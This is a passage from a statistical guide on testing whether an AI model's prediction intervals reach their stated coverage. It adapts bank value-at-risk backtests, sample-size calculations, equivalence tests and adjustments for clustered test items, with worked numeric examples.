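These problems are worst for banks, because their one-year tests of 99% VaR involve so few exceptions. *Testing the test* (Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti, 2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, plots the p-value of Kupiec's test against the number of exceptions. With 1,000 days, the range of counts that pass was fairly symmetric. With 250 days or a 99.5% level, it was skewed and cut off at zero, which made it hard to reject a risk model with no exceptions. At 99.5% over 250 days, a record with no exceptions gives an LR of only 2.5, so no possible record could lead the test to reject the model for being too cautious.

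Later simulations disagree about how often Kupiec's test rejects calibrated models. For each sample size, Małecka (2021), in *Industry Standard and Econometric Standard*, simulated 10,000 records of hits and misses at the correct rate. For 99% VaR over 250 days, Kupiec's test rejected only 1.5% of them when the intended rate was 5%. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou also found a rate well below 5% in this case. But Berkowitz and colleagues found that their version of the test rejected 12.2% of the time when the intended rate was 10%.

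The likely explanation is that they treated records with no exceptions differently. Over 250 days, such a record has an LR of 5.0, which is enough for rejection. When the intended false-alarm rate is 5%, exact calculation gives Kupiec's test an actual rate of 9.5% if these records count as rejections and 1.4% if they don't. Małecka's 1.5% is consistent with not counting them. When the intended rate is 10%, counting them gives exactly the 12.2% that Berkowitz and colleagues found. An evaluator using someone else's software should therefore check what it does with a record that has no misses.

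Małecka prefers the z test, partly because its false-alarm rate over 250 days was 4.4%, much closer to the intended 5%. But a record with no exceptions gives a *z* of only −1.6, so over 250 days this test can never reject a risk model for having too few exceptions. All its false alarms come from records with too many, so the supposedly two-sided test is really one-sided, which can't be seen from a false-alarm rate close to 5%.

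The chi-square approximation works much better when misses are common and there are hundreds of items. For 90% VaR, Argyropoulos and Panopoulou found that Kupiec's test had a false-alarm rate within 1.5 percentage points of the intended 5%, even with one year of data. AI evaluators who use 90% intervals will therefore have less trouble than banks if they have 250 items, but not if they have twenty.

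### Simulated p-values

Berkowitz and colleagues avoided the approximations by simulating p-values. Their method generates records from a calibrated model, in which each item independently has the nominal probability of being a miss, and calculates the test statistic for each record. The p-value is roughly the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one. They used 9,999 simulated records for each p-value when they compared the power of different tests.

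Because misses come in whole numbers, many simulated records will have the same statistic as the real one. Berkowitz and colleagues broke these ties by giving every record, real or simulated, a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a tied record only if its number was at least as high as the real record's. This makes the false-alarm rate exactly what the evaluator intended, but the verdict can then depend on the random numbers. For two misses in sixty, the simulated p-value of Kupiec's statistic would fall anywhere between about 2.8% and 6.8%, so a 5% test would reject the model about 55% of the time on the same data.

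When the test depends only on the number of misses, an exact calculation is better than simulation because everyone who repeats it gets the same answer. A result that can change between simulation runs is hard to justify to whoever built the model. Simulation is more useful for statistics that also depend on the order of the misses, because their exact distribution takes more work to calculate.

### A confidence interval for the true coverage

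The evaluator can also calculate which values of true coverage are compatible with eleven misses. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, contains every value that a binomial test with 2.5% on each side would not reject. The model would have eleven or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time if its true coverage were 69.6%, and eleven or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 90.5%. The observed coverage is 81.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for true coverage therefore runs from 69.6% to 90.5%.

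This interval just includes 90%, which agrees with the two-sided exact tests. An evaluator who chose a one-sided test can instead calculate a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% on one side. The 95% upper bound on true coverage is then 89.4%, which agrees with the one-sided test's rejection of 90%. The usual normal-approximation formula would give a two-sided interval from 71.9% to 91.5%, which is slightly too narrow and too high.

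The interval is more useful than a verdict alone because it shows how large the error could be. The builder who could tolerate coverage down to 85% learns from the one-sided test that the model is probably overprecise, but not whether the error is large enough to matter. Sixty items are too few to settle this, because the interval includes both 88%, which the builder would accept, and 72%, which is well below the builder's limit.

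With ten times as many items, or 600, 74 misses would give almost the same one-sided p-value, about 3.6%. The verdict would be the same, but the interval would run from about 85% to 90%. The builder could keep using the model, because its error would almost certainly be within the tolerance.

Reporting the interval matters just as much when the model passes. If it had missed exactly six items in sixty, its observed coverage would be exactly 90% and no test would reject the model. The 95% interval for its true coverage would still run from 79.5% to 96.2%, so the builder couldn't rule out true coverage as low as 80%.

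## How many items the coverage test needs

With sixty items, the builder couldn't tell a harmless shortfall from a harmful one. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the shortfall. Four items are enough to detect that 99% intervals have a true coverage of 65%. It takes about 65 items to detect that 90% intervals have a true coverage of 79%, and about 260 to detect that 99% intervals have a true coverage of 97%. These numbers assume a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%. They also assume that the items are independent, so that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another more likely.

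### Calculating power step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect 90% intervals whose true coverage is 79%, the best model's coverage on Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions. The evaluator first guesses a number of items, say sixty, and finds the rejection threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the test must reject only at eleven or more misses, as in the invented example.

The next step is to assume that the model is as bad as feared, so that each item is a miss with probability 21%. Power is the probability that such a model reaches the threshold:

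Power = Σ (from x = 11 to 60) of C(60, x) × 0.21ˣ × 0.79⁶⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 74%

Here C(60, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the 60 items miss. Since 74% is below 80%, the evaluator adds items and repeats both steps. With 63 items, the threshold is still eleven, the false-alarm rate is 4.7%, and the power is 79.8%.

With 64 items, a calibrated model has eleven or more misses with probability 5.2%, so the threshold must rise to twelve, and power falls to 72%. Power doesn't get back above 80% until there are 69 items. It rises and falls like this because misses come in whole numbers, which is why "about 65" is a better answer than any exact figure. An evaluator with 64 items could accept a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, or drop one item at random before any outcomes are known.

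In the invented example, the one-sided test rejected the model after eleven misses in sixty. By the same calculation, if the model's true coverage is exactly the 82% observed, a second test on sixty new items would reject it only 55% of the time.

### The number of items for different errors

Each row of this table gives the smallest number of items with power of at least 80% (to the nearest percentage point) and a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. All figures are exact binomial probabilities for a one-sided test.

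| Nominal level | True coverage | Items | Misses that lead to rejection | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 65% | 4 | 1 or more | 3.9% | 82% |
| 95% | 46% | 5 | 2 or more | 2.3% | 86% |
| 90% | 61.5% | 13 | 4 or more | 3.4% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 17 | 7 or more | 3.8% | 83% |
| 90% | 70% | 25 | 6 or more | 3.3% | 81% |
| 90% | 79% | 63 | 11 or more | 4.7% | 80% |
| 99% | 97% | 261 | 6 or more | 4.9% | 80% |
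| 90% | 85% | 262 | 35 or more | 4.8% | 80% |

Researchers have measured most of the upper rows' large errors in language models, and a test can catch them with few items. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals for causal effects, which have 46% coverage, would probably fail a test of five items. Better models make smaller errors, which take many more items to detect. The builder, who loses money once coverage falls below 85%, needs 262 finished projects, which would take more than six years at forty a year.

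The four-item test rejects a model if any of its 99% intervals misses, because a calibrated model would rarely miss even once on four items. The test reliably detects only large errors. Intervals with a true coverage of 90% miss ten times as often as they should, but they would still pass 66% of the time.

Kupiec proposed a similar test for banks that uses only the time until the first miss, meaning the first day when losses exceed the value-at-risk (VaR). As *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* points out, a 99% VaR model passes this test even if its first miss comes on day seven. A miss in the first six days leads to rejection, but a model that misses on 3% of days instead of 1% has only a 17% chance of missing that early.

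### How quickly the number grows

A formula based on the normal approximation is useful for planning. If p₀ is the nominal miss rate and p₁ the true one, the number of items for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power is roughly

N ≈ [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate, since a normal variable exceeds its mean by that many standard deviations 5% of the time. The 0.842 comes from the power in the same way. For 90% intervals with 85% coverage, the formula gives 252 items, close to the exact 262. The formula is less accurate when a calibrated model would have very few misses. For 99% intervals with 97% coverage, it gives 236 items instead of 261.

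Halving the size of the error roughly quadruples the number of items, because the error is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared. A builder whose overruns cost $10 million each would therefore need about 5,700 items to catch a true coverage of 89%.

The other choices have less effect on the number of items needed. A two-sided test that allows 2.5% in each direction needs about a quarter more items than a one-sided test. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires a little over 40% more. An evaluator who can't collect enough items will therefore gain much more by accepting a larger detectable error than by accepting a higher false-alarm rate or lower power.

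### Which nominal level to ask for

A model that makes its intervals too narrow will usually lose fewer points of coverage at the 99% level than at the 90% level, so the last two rows of the table are misleading as a case for testing 99% intervals. They suggest that a 2-point error at the 99% level is as easy to catch as a 5-point error at the 90% level, since misses at 99% are so rare that even a few extra ones stand out.

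A fairer comparison of confidence levels uses intervals that are too narrow by the same proportion. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed and its intervals are an eighth too narrow at every level. The evaluator then needs, by the formula, about 250 items to catch this with 90% intervals, about 270 with 80% or 95%, and about 430 with 99%.

Heavy tails make the difference much larger. If the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, detecting intervals that are too narrow by the same amount takes about 610 items at the 90% level and about 3,500 at the 99% level. Many of the values outside a 99% interval lie far beyond its ends, so moving the ends slightly inwards adds few misses. Karimalis and colleagues also found that the shape of the distribution of a bank's profits and losses can greatly affect how often a test fails to reject a wrong risk model.

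An evaluator who is free to choose the level should therefore ask for 90% intervals. According to *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, even the international committee that made banks backtest at 99% recognised that lower levels would suit validation better. If people will rely on the 99% intervals, however, the evaluator should test those. Language models' coverage tends to fall further short as the requested level rises, so good 90% intervals don't guarantee good 99% ones.

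### Kupiec's figures for banks

Banks face nearly the hardest case in the table. If a bank's losses exceed its 1% VaR on 3% of days, its true coverage is 97% instead of 99%. Campbell reports that Kupiec's test has a 65% chance of detecting this error after one year and about a 90% chance after two. Campbell also calculates that the error would make the bank's capital requirement about 20% too small if its profits and losses were normally distributed, and 27% too small if they followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

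Campbell links the 65% to a threshold of eight exceptions in 255 days, and says that this threshold has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither figure fits the binomial distribution:

| Exceptions in 255 days | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 4.5% | 78% |
| 7 or more | 1.5% | 65% |
| 8 or more | 0.5% | 50% |

*Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* reproduces Kupiec's table, in which a risk model is rejected at seven or more exceptions in 255 days. For 510 days, the threshold is eleven. A bank with a true exception rate of 3% has a 90% chance of reaching eleven, which matches the two-year figure. So Kupiec's power figures are correct, and Campbell's threshold is one too high.

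The test could also get more power from one year of data (250 days). Its threshold comes from the chi-square approximation and a two-sided test, and its actual false-alarm rate for too many exceptions is only 1.5%. A one-sided exact test would reject at six or more exceptions, which would raise the power from 65% to 78% and keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. Rejecting at five or more would raise the power to 87%, but it would also reject a correct risk model 11% of the time.

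If a test uses two years of data instead of one, the supervisor can check the bank's VaR only half as often, as Campbell notes. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou still recommend two years as the better compromise, and describe one-year tests as powerless. The delay is a worse problem for an AI evaluator, because developers may have replaced the model by the time two years of outcomes are in.

Kupiec's table also shows that a wide range of results passes at the 90% level. With 255 items, a model passes with 17 to 35 misses, an observed coverage of 86.3% to 93.3%. With 1,000 items, it passes with 82 to 119 misses, or 88.1% to 91.8%.

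### Why underprecision is harder to see

With 99% intervals, a model can miss far more often than the expected 1% of the time, but the strongest possible evidence of underprecision (intervals that are too wide) is a record with no misses. A calibrated model will often produce that record too.

If a calibrated model's intervals have coverage c, it has no misses in N items with probability cᴺ. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfect record is grounds for rejection only if this probability is 5% or less. Solving cᴺ ≤ 0.05 for N gives

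N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

The minimum is 14 items for 80% intervals, 29 for 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. With fewer items, the evaluator can't show underprecision even if the model gives an infinite interval every time.

These numbers are easy to remember because N is about 3 divided by the nominal miss rate, which gives 15, 30, 60 and 300. The approximation works because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of c is close to −(1 − c) when c is close to 1. Doctors call it the *rule of three* and use it to interpret drug trials with no serious side effects. If none of 300 patients had one, the doctor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/300, or 1%. Likewise, if a model's 99% intervals have no misses in 300 items, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, which would mean the intervals are too wide.

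With one miss, the evaluator needs 46 items instead of 29 at the 90% level, and 473 instead of 299 at the 99% level. A two-sided test with a 2.5% significance level for underprecision needs 36 and 368 items, respectively, even with no misses.

Underprecision is harder to detect than overprecision, by an amount that depends on the nominal level and the size of the error. Suppose again that a model's errors are normally distributed. If its 99% intervals are half as wide as they should be, their true coverage is 80%, and a test on 14 items has an 80% chance of rejecting them. If they are twice as wide as they should be, they almost never miss, and the test needs 299 items. At the 90% level, detecting the same two errors takes 12 and 29 items. The relative gap is even smaller for mild errors at this level. By the normal approximation, it takes about 145 items to detect 90% intervals that are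 too narrow by a factor of 1.19, and about 185 to detect intervals that are too wide by the same factor. An evaluator who worries about excessive caution therefore has another reason to ask for 90% intervals.

### Passing the test is not proof of calibration

All these calculations concern how to reject a model. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because a poorly calibrated model can easily pass when there are few items. With four 90% intervals and a one-sided test, for example, rejection takes three misses, so a model with a true coverage of 50% would pass 69% of the time.

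No number of items can prove that the true coverage is exactly 90%, because the results will always fit 89.9% about as well. An evaluator can, however, show that it is above some lower limit, which is where the tolerance comes in. This requires an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model is not good enough and accepts it only if the misses are too few for that assumption to be believable. (When only one limit matters, statisticians often call this a non-inferiority test.)

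For example, suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's 99% intervals have a true coverage above 97%. With 303 items, a model whose true coverage was exactly 97% would average about nine misses and would have four or fewer only 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore accepts the model if it has four misses or fewer. A model whose true coverage is 99% has an 81% chance of passing, so the test needs about 300 items for 80% power.

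A shorter test of 99 items can also establish coverage above 97%, but only if there are no misses. A model with a true coverage of 99% has a 37% chance of meeting that condition. The longer test allows up to four misses in 303 items, but a model with a true coverage of 98%, which is above the threshold, would pass it only 27% of the time.

The builder needs 274 items to show that coverage is above 85%, and can accept the model if at most 31 are misses. A calibrated model has an 80% chance of passing. With 60 items, the builder could accept the model only if there were four misses or fewer, and a calibrated model would have a 27% chance of passing.

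### Tests that presume the model is adequate

Valentin also builds a tolerance into the test, but for the opposite reason. With enough items, a test will reject any model that isn't perfectly calibrated. About 23,000 items would give a one-sided test an 80% chance of rejecting 90% intervals whose true coverage is 89.5%, an error hardly any user would care about. A simulator can easily supply that many outcomes. Valentin therefore tests whether coverage is at least 90% minus a tolerance, rather than exactly 90%, and suggests tolerances of 1 to 5 percentage points. The test rejects the model only if its intervals miss more often than that lower coverage could plausibly explain.

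The one-sided version presumes that the model is adequate until the results show otherwise, although Valentin calls it an equivalence test. With a 5-point tolerance and a 5% false-alarm rate, no model could fail a one-item test. With sixty items, the test rejects a model that misses fifteen or more. A model with a true coverage of 79%, well below the 85% limit, would still pass 73% of the time.

The two kinds of test can be compared on the same sixty items:

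| Misses in sixty | Is coverage above 85%? |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Established |
| 5 to 14 | Undecided: the model passes Valentin's test but fails the equivalence test |
| 15 or more | Rejected by both |

The eleven misses in the invented example fall in the undecided range. As the evaluator adds items, this range narrows relative to the number of items. With 600 items, it runs from about 76 to 105 misses.

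Valentin's version makes sense when items are plentiful, or for monitoring a model that has already passed a stricter test. It is a poor basis for approving a model for high-stakes work with few resolved items, because the developer would benefit from having little evidence. Requiring the developer to show adequate coverage would give them a reason to collect more items.

### What happened when researchers tried this with human experts

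People who elicit forecasts from experts have the same problem with small samples. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, examined the usual practice of comparing an expert's hit rate directly with the stated level, often on fewer than twenty questions. Taken literally, this practice counts an expert as calibrated only if the two match exactly. With thirteen questions and 80% intervals, no expert can pass, because 80% of thirteen isn't a whole number. The method also gets worse with more data. An expert with calibrated 90% intervals has a 39% chance of an exact match on ten questions, but only an 8% chance on 250.

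Dharmarathne and colleagues considered approving a badly calibrated expert a worse error than rejecting a good one, so they used an equivalence test. For 90% intervals, an expert had to show that their true coverage was between 85% and 95%. The researchers then calculated how many hits would be enough for tests of 10 to 250 questions.

With 80 questions or fewer, no number of hits is enough to pass outright. The best possible result is a borderline count, for which passing or failing is decided at random. With 100 questions, an expert passes outright only with exactly 91 hits, which a calibrated expert gets 13% of the time. With 250 questions, an expert passes outright with 223 to 231 hits, and a calibrated expert has a 63% chance of doing so. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 320 questions. This is more than the builder's 274 because the expert also has to rule out intervals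 that are too wide.

The researchers also applied the test to two real groups of experts. In the first, 58 people had estimated future events on the Great Barrier Reef and answered thirteen questions to check their calibration. The researchers examined the 80% intervals of three of them, who had hit rates of 69%, 75% and 77%, and none of the three passed. In the second, 21 experts had answered sixteen questions for a Japanese programme on the geological disposal of radioactive waste. The best of them got fourteen hits with 90% intervals, a borderline count decided by a random draw, and failed. A calibrated expert would also have failed most of the time, so these results don't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

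Dharmarathne and colleagues concluded that formally testing experts' calibration may be "prohibitively expensive", since experts will rarely answer even fifty extra questions. AI models can answer thousands, but the evaluator still needs to know the true answers, so the same sample sizes apply, counting only items whose answers are known.

The number of items needed multiplies when an evaluator wants to establish the same thing for several groups. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI services that sort users' requests and state a probability for each answer. An application might act on an answer automatically if the probability is high enough and otherwise pass the request to a person. For each of 51 languages, the study looked for a probability cut-off that would keep the error rate among the automatic answers to at most 5%. When a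 cut-off was chosen simply because it met this limit on half of the requests, the error rate on the other half exceeded 5% about half the time.

Yao and colleagues also tried a test that approves a cut-off only if the data show that errors are within the limit. Under the formula for a perfect record, 59 automatic answers without an error would be enough, but real services make some errors. The test approved a cut-off in more than half of cases on only two of the three services, and only with 300 or more labelled requests per language. For 51 languages, that is at least 15,300 labels.

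## Checking whether the misses come together

The sample sizes so far assume that the items are independent, but real test items often aren't. Suppose the sixty items in the invented example are the costs of five building projects in each of twelve cities. If builders in one city go on strike, all five projects there may cost more than the model expected, so five misses may reflect a single mistake. The same can happen when one official report resolves several items, when their true values come from the same flawed source, or when they concern a topic on which the model's knowledge is out of date.

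### How many independent items sixty are worth

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the *design effect*. Write a miss as 1 and a hit as 0. If the miss rate is p, a single item has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for calibrated 90% intervals. Let ρ be the correlation between any two items in the same group. The number of misses in a group of m items then has the variance

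m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is the variance the items would have if they were independent. The second adds the covariance of each item with each of the other m − 1. Grouping therefore multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective number of items*, the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

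With five projects per city and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the sixty items count as about 27 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 means that if one project in a city is a miss, another project there has a 37% chance of being a miss, instead of 10%.

Adding projects in the same twelve cities helps little. With twenty projects per city, the evaluator would have 240 items, but they would count as only 36 independent ones, and no number of projects could raise that count above 12/0.3 = 40. Sixty projects in sixty unrelated cities would count as the full sixty. For items in groups of five, the sample sizes in the previous section grow by a factor of 2.2. The evaluator needs about 139 items instead of 63 to detect a true coverage of 79%, and the builder needs about 576 instead of 262 to detect 85%.

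### The eleven misses again

If the items were independent, a calibrated model would have a 3.4% chance of eleven or more misses in sixty items, so the one-sided test would reject calibration at eleven misses. With a design effect of 2.2, the standard deviation of the number of misses rises from 2.3 to 3.4. Eleven misses are then only 1.45 standard deviations above the expected six, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 7.3%.

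Another shortcut is to treat the result as five misses in 27 independent items, which gives a binomial p-value of 13%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the effective number of items in a binomial formula is only a rough heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance, not the whole distribution.

A more careful calculation draws each city's miss rate from a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and enough spread to give misses in the same city a correlation of 0.3. A calibrated model then has eleven or more misses 10.6% of the time. All three methods reverse the test's original result, and rejecting the model would now take thirteen misses. An evaluator who ignored the correlation within cities and rejected at eleven would have a false-alarm rate of 10.6% instead of the 3.4% they expected.

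The original verdict was fragile anyway. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the p-value to 6.2% in the same calculation.

### How strongly real test items are related

Correlations between items from the same source range from almost 0 to almost 1 in AI benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between school mathematics problems generated from the same template. The score on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 when they came from a hundred. Qiu also found a correlation of only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software repository.

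*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions for the same rule was about 0.9, so the design effect was about 40 and the whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions.

These figures describe right and wrong answers, so they are only a rough guide to misses on intervals. But even small correlations matter when groups are large. Vivalt's forecasts of economics results came from a few dozen papers, with roughly forty questions per paper. With groups that large, a correlation of 0.1 would make 1,440 questions only as informative as 294 independent ones.

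### Christoffersen's three tests

Bank supervisors have another reason to worry about exceptions that come together. A bank may survive four large losses spread over a year but fail after four in one week. Campbell points out that a test of the number of exceptions can't distinguish the two cases.

*Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) proposed a framework that covers both problems. Correct *unconditional coverage* means that misses occur at the nominal rate overall. *Independence* means that earlier misses don't help predict later ones. *Conditional coverage* combines the two, so the probability of a miss is always the nominal rate, whatever happened before. Each property has its own test. Kupiec's test checks unconditional coverage, and the independence test checks whether a miss is more or less likely directly after another miss. Statisticians call the independence test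 a *Markov test* because it assumes that only the previous item matters.

Suppose the sixty items resolve one at a time, and the misses are items 8, 17–20, 29, 38–40, 47 and 55. The evaluator sorts the 59 pairs of successive items into a two-by-two table:

| | Next item is a hit | Next item is a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| After a miss | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The model missed 12.5% of the time after a hit and 45.5% of the time after a miss. If order made no difference, both rates would be close to the overall rate of 11/59, or 18.6%.

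Let n₀₁ be the number of times a miss followed a hit, and name the other three counts in the same way, with 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. Let π₀₁ and π₁₁ be the miss rates after a hit and after a miss, and π the overall rate. The likelihood-ratio statistic for independence is

LR_ind = 2 × [ n₀₀ ln((1 − π₀₁)/(1 − π)) + n₀₁ ln(π₀₁/π) + n₁₀ ln((1 − π₁₁)/(1 − π)) + n₁₁ ln(π₁₁/π) ]

In the example,

LR_ind = 2 × (3.058 − 2.399 − 2.399 + 4.456) ≈ 5.43.

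This exceeds the critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects independence, with a p-value of 2.0%.

The coverage statistic for the same 59 items is 4.01. It differs slightly from the earlier 3.81 because the first item has no predecessor and drops out. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, shows that the joint statistic is simply the sum of the other two:

LR_joint = LR_coverage + LR_ind = 4.01 + 5.43 = 9.44

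The joint test checks two things at once, so its critical value is 5.99. The p-value is 0.9%, so the joint test also rejects the model.

Pajhede suggests using the two parts to find out whether a rejection came from coverage, dependence or both. But the critical value for the coverage part assumes independent items, so once the independence test has rejected, a coverage statistic of 4.01 is much weaker evidence than it looks. In this example, the miss rate is 33 percentage points higher after a miss than after a hit. This roughly doubles the variance of the miss count, so the sixty items give about as much information about coverage as thirty independent ones.

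The chi-square critical values are also approximate. In Pajhede's simulations of 500 items, the joint test falsely rejected 5.0% of the time for 90% intervals, as intended, but only 1.1% for 99% intervals. Wallis (2001) recast Christoffersen's tests as tests on tables of counts and considered their exact distributions in small samples. To test independence, the evaluator can also count the possible orders directly. Across all orders of eleven misses and 49 hits, a miss directly follows another miss 1.8 times on average, and five or more times in 1.3% of orders.

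### When a joint test detects less

A joint test of coverage and independence can be worse at detecting clustered misses than a test of independence alone. Campbell gives the example of a 5% value-at-risk (VaR) figure that losses exceed 20% of the time after a previous miss and 4.2% of the time otherwise, for a correct average of 5%. With one year of daily data, the independence test detected the problem 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. Testing coverage as well raised the critical value but added little to the test statistic, because coverage was correct.

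An evaluator who already suspects one kind of error should therefore test for that kind. The joint test is a reasonable choice when either kind could be present.

### Measuring the gaps between misses

The Markov test only checks for dependence between one item and the next. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) proposed testing the gaps between misses instead. If a model's 90% intervals are calibrated and its misses are independent, the average gap is ten items, and the chance that the next item is a miss stays at 10% however long ago the last miss was. When misses come in clusters, there are too many short gaps and too many long ones.

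The test fits a *Weibull distribution* to the gaps, in which the chance of a miss after a gap of length D is proportional to D^(b−1). If b is 1, the chance is constant, as it should be. If b is below 1, the chance is highest just after a miss and then falls, so misses cluster. The test compares the likelihood of the gaps under the best-fitting b with their likelihood under b = 1. It treats the stretches before the first miss and after the last one as incomplete gaps, because only their minimum lengths are known.

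Christoffersen and Pelletier compared the tests on simulated bank portfolios with calm and turbulent periods. The bank calculated its VaR from its past 250 days of returns, so the figure was slow to rise when markets became turbulent, and exceptions came in clusters. With 1,250 days of data, a 5% VaR and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the duration test rejected the bank's VaR 65.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the Markov test.

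Christoffersen and Pelletier dropped every simulated record with fewer than two exceptions, because the test can't use such records. This raises the reported power, since clustering can't be detected in those records. It can hardly have affected the 65.2% and 29.8% figures, because a 5% VaR should produce about 62 exceptions in 1,250 days. But it matters for a 1% VaR over 500 days, which should produce about five. In one set of simulations at that level, the Markov test's power fell from 33.2% to 29.4% when the record grew from 500 to 750 days. More data can't actually make clustering harder to detect, and they attribute such reversals to the dropped records.

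Berkowitz and colleagues had the same problem with real bank data. They couldn't calculate their duration tests for the business line that had only one exception in 623 days.

### Patterns that each test overlooks

Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, proposed a simpler test based on the gaps between misses. It adds up the squared lengths of the gaps, including the stretches before the first miss and after the last. The sum is small when misses are evenly spread and large when long stretches without a miss separate them. The evaluator compares it with the sums from simulated records that have the same number of misses placed at random.

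This test and the Markov test can reach opposite conclusions. The table compares the order used above with one in which all eleven misses fall in the second half of the record:

| Items that miss | Markov statistic (rejects above 3.84) | Sum of squared gaps (average in random order: 512) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 17–20, 29, 38–40, 47, 55 | 5.43 | 450 |
| 31, 34, 37, 38, 41, 44, 47, 50, 51, 55, 58 | 0.00 | 1,046 |

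In the first record, short runs of misses are spread evenly over the sixty items. The Markov test detects the runs, but the sum of squares is below average because no long stretch is free of misses. In the second record, a miss is no more likely after a miss than after a hit, so the Markov test doesn't detect the pattern, but fewer than one random order in a hundred would produce as large a sum of squares. The Weibull test detects neither pattern, with statistics of about 0.2 and 0.5, so its advantage in long bank records doesn't carry over to these eleven misses.

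An evaluator would see the second pattern if a model's intervals became too narrow halfway through the test, perhaps because its knowledge had gone out of date. Ziggel and colleagues simulated a similar problem by changing the probability of an exception from one quarter of the record to the next. Their test did at least as well as the alternatives in 45 of 54 settings. The Markov and Weibull tests were noticeably better than chance only when the changes were large.

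The Markov test can also fail to detect delayed effects. In Campbell's example, a miss makes another more likely a week later but not the next day. Pajhede extended the test to check whether any of the last k items was a miss, with k set to 5, 10 or 20. In simulations with 1,000 days of data, looking back ten days roughly doubled the share of faulty VaR figures that the joint test rejected. However, the evaluator has to choose k beforehand.

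### When the order means nothing

Unlike trading days, questions in an AI benchmark usually have no natural order. The Markov test may therefore give different results depending on whether the evaluator sorts them by topic, by difficulty or alphabetically.

Ordering the items by resolution date makes sense when time matters, for example when the model sees each outcome before it gives its next interval. A run of misses then suggests that the model isn't learning from its errors. It doesn't suggest this if the model gave all sixty intervals on the same day, because the model had no chance to revise the rest after the first miss. A strike the following month could push five costs above their upper bounds even if the model had allowed for strikes correctly. Those misses would be related, but they wouldn't be a sign of poor calibration. The evaluator should still use the smaller effective number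 of items in the coverage test.

When time doesn't matter, the evaluator can compare groups with a *permutation test*. Suppose one city has four of the eleven misses, another has three, four more have one each, and the remaining six have none. The four misses in the first city form six pairs and the three in the second form three, for a total of nine same-city pairs. The evaluator then shuffles the hits and misses among the sixty projects thousands of times and counts the same-city pairs of misses after each shuffle. The average is 3.7 pairs, and only 0.7% of shuffles produce nine or more. This is strong evidence that misses in the same city are related.

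The permutation test needs no formula for the distribution of the misses and doesn't assume that the true coverage is 90%. But it can detect only the grouping the evaluator thought of. If the misses cluster by construction firm and each firm works in many cities, shuffling across cities may not detect this. The evaluator should choose the groups before the outcomes are known.

A cause that affects all sixty items is worse, because no test on those items can reveal it. If every project depends on the same national steel price, the sixty items may provide little more information than one observation, even if the misses look random. Only items from other years or countries would reveal the problem.

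A rejection also doesn't show why the misses came together. The two bad cities may have had strikes, or the model may always give intervals that are too narrow there, as with the tunnel estimates in the earlier example. Testing the model on new projects in the same cities would help distinguish these causes, because a consistent fault would recur and a strike probably wouldn't.

### Error bars that allow for groups

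The evaluator may also want an error bar for coverage that takes the groups into account. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for AI benchmarks with related questions. For the miss rate, the formula amounts to comparing each group's number of misses with the number it would have at the overall rate:

SE = (1/N) × √[ Σ (misses in group − items in group × overall miss rate)² ]

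In the example, each city would have 5 × 11/60 ≈ 0.92 misses at the overall rate. The differences from this are 3.08 for the city with four misses, 2.08 for the one with three, 0.08 for the four with one and −0.92 for the six with none. The formula gives a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.0 if the evaluator ignores the grouping by city. The 95% interval for the model's true coverage runs from about 67% to 96%, which includes 90%.

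Miller found that this correction could be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

The formula is unreliable when there are few groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, about fifty groups is the standard minimum, and tests with 11 to 20 groups have false-alarm rates of 8–12% when the intended rate is 5%. The twelve cities are in that range, so even 7.2 points is probably too small. With only one group, the formula always gives a standard error of zero, because the group's miss rate is the overall rate.

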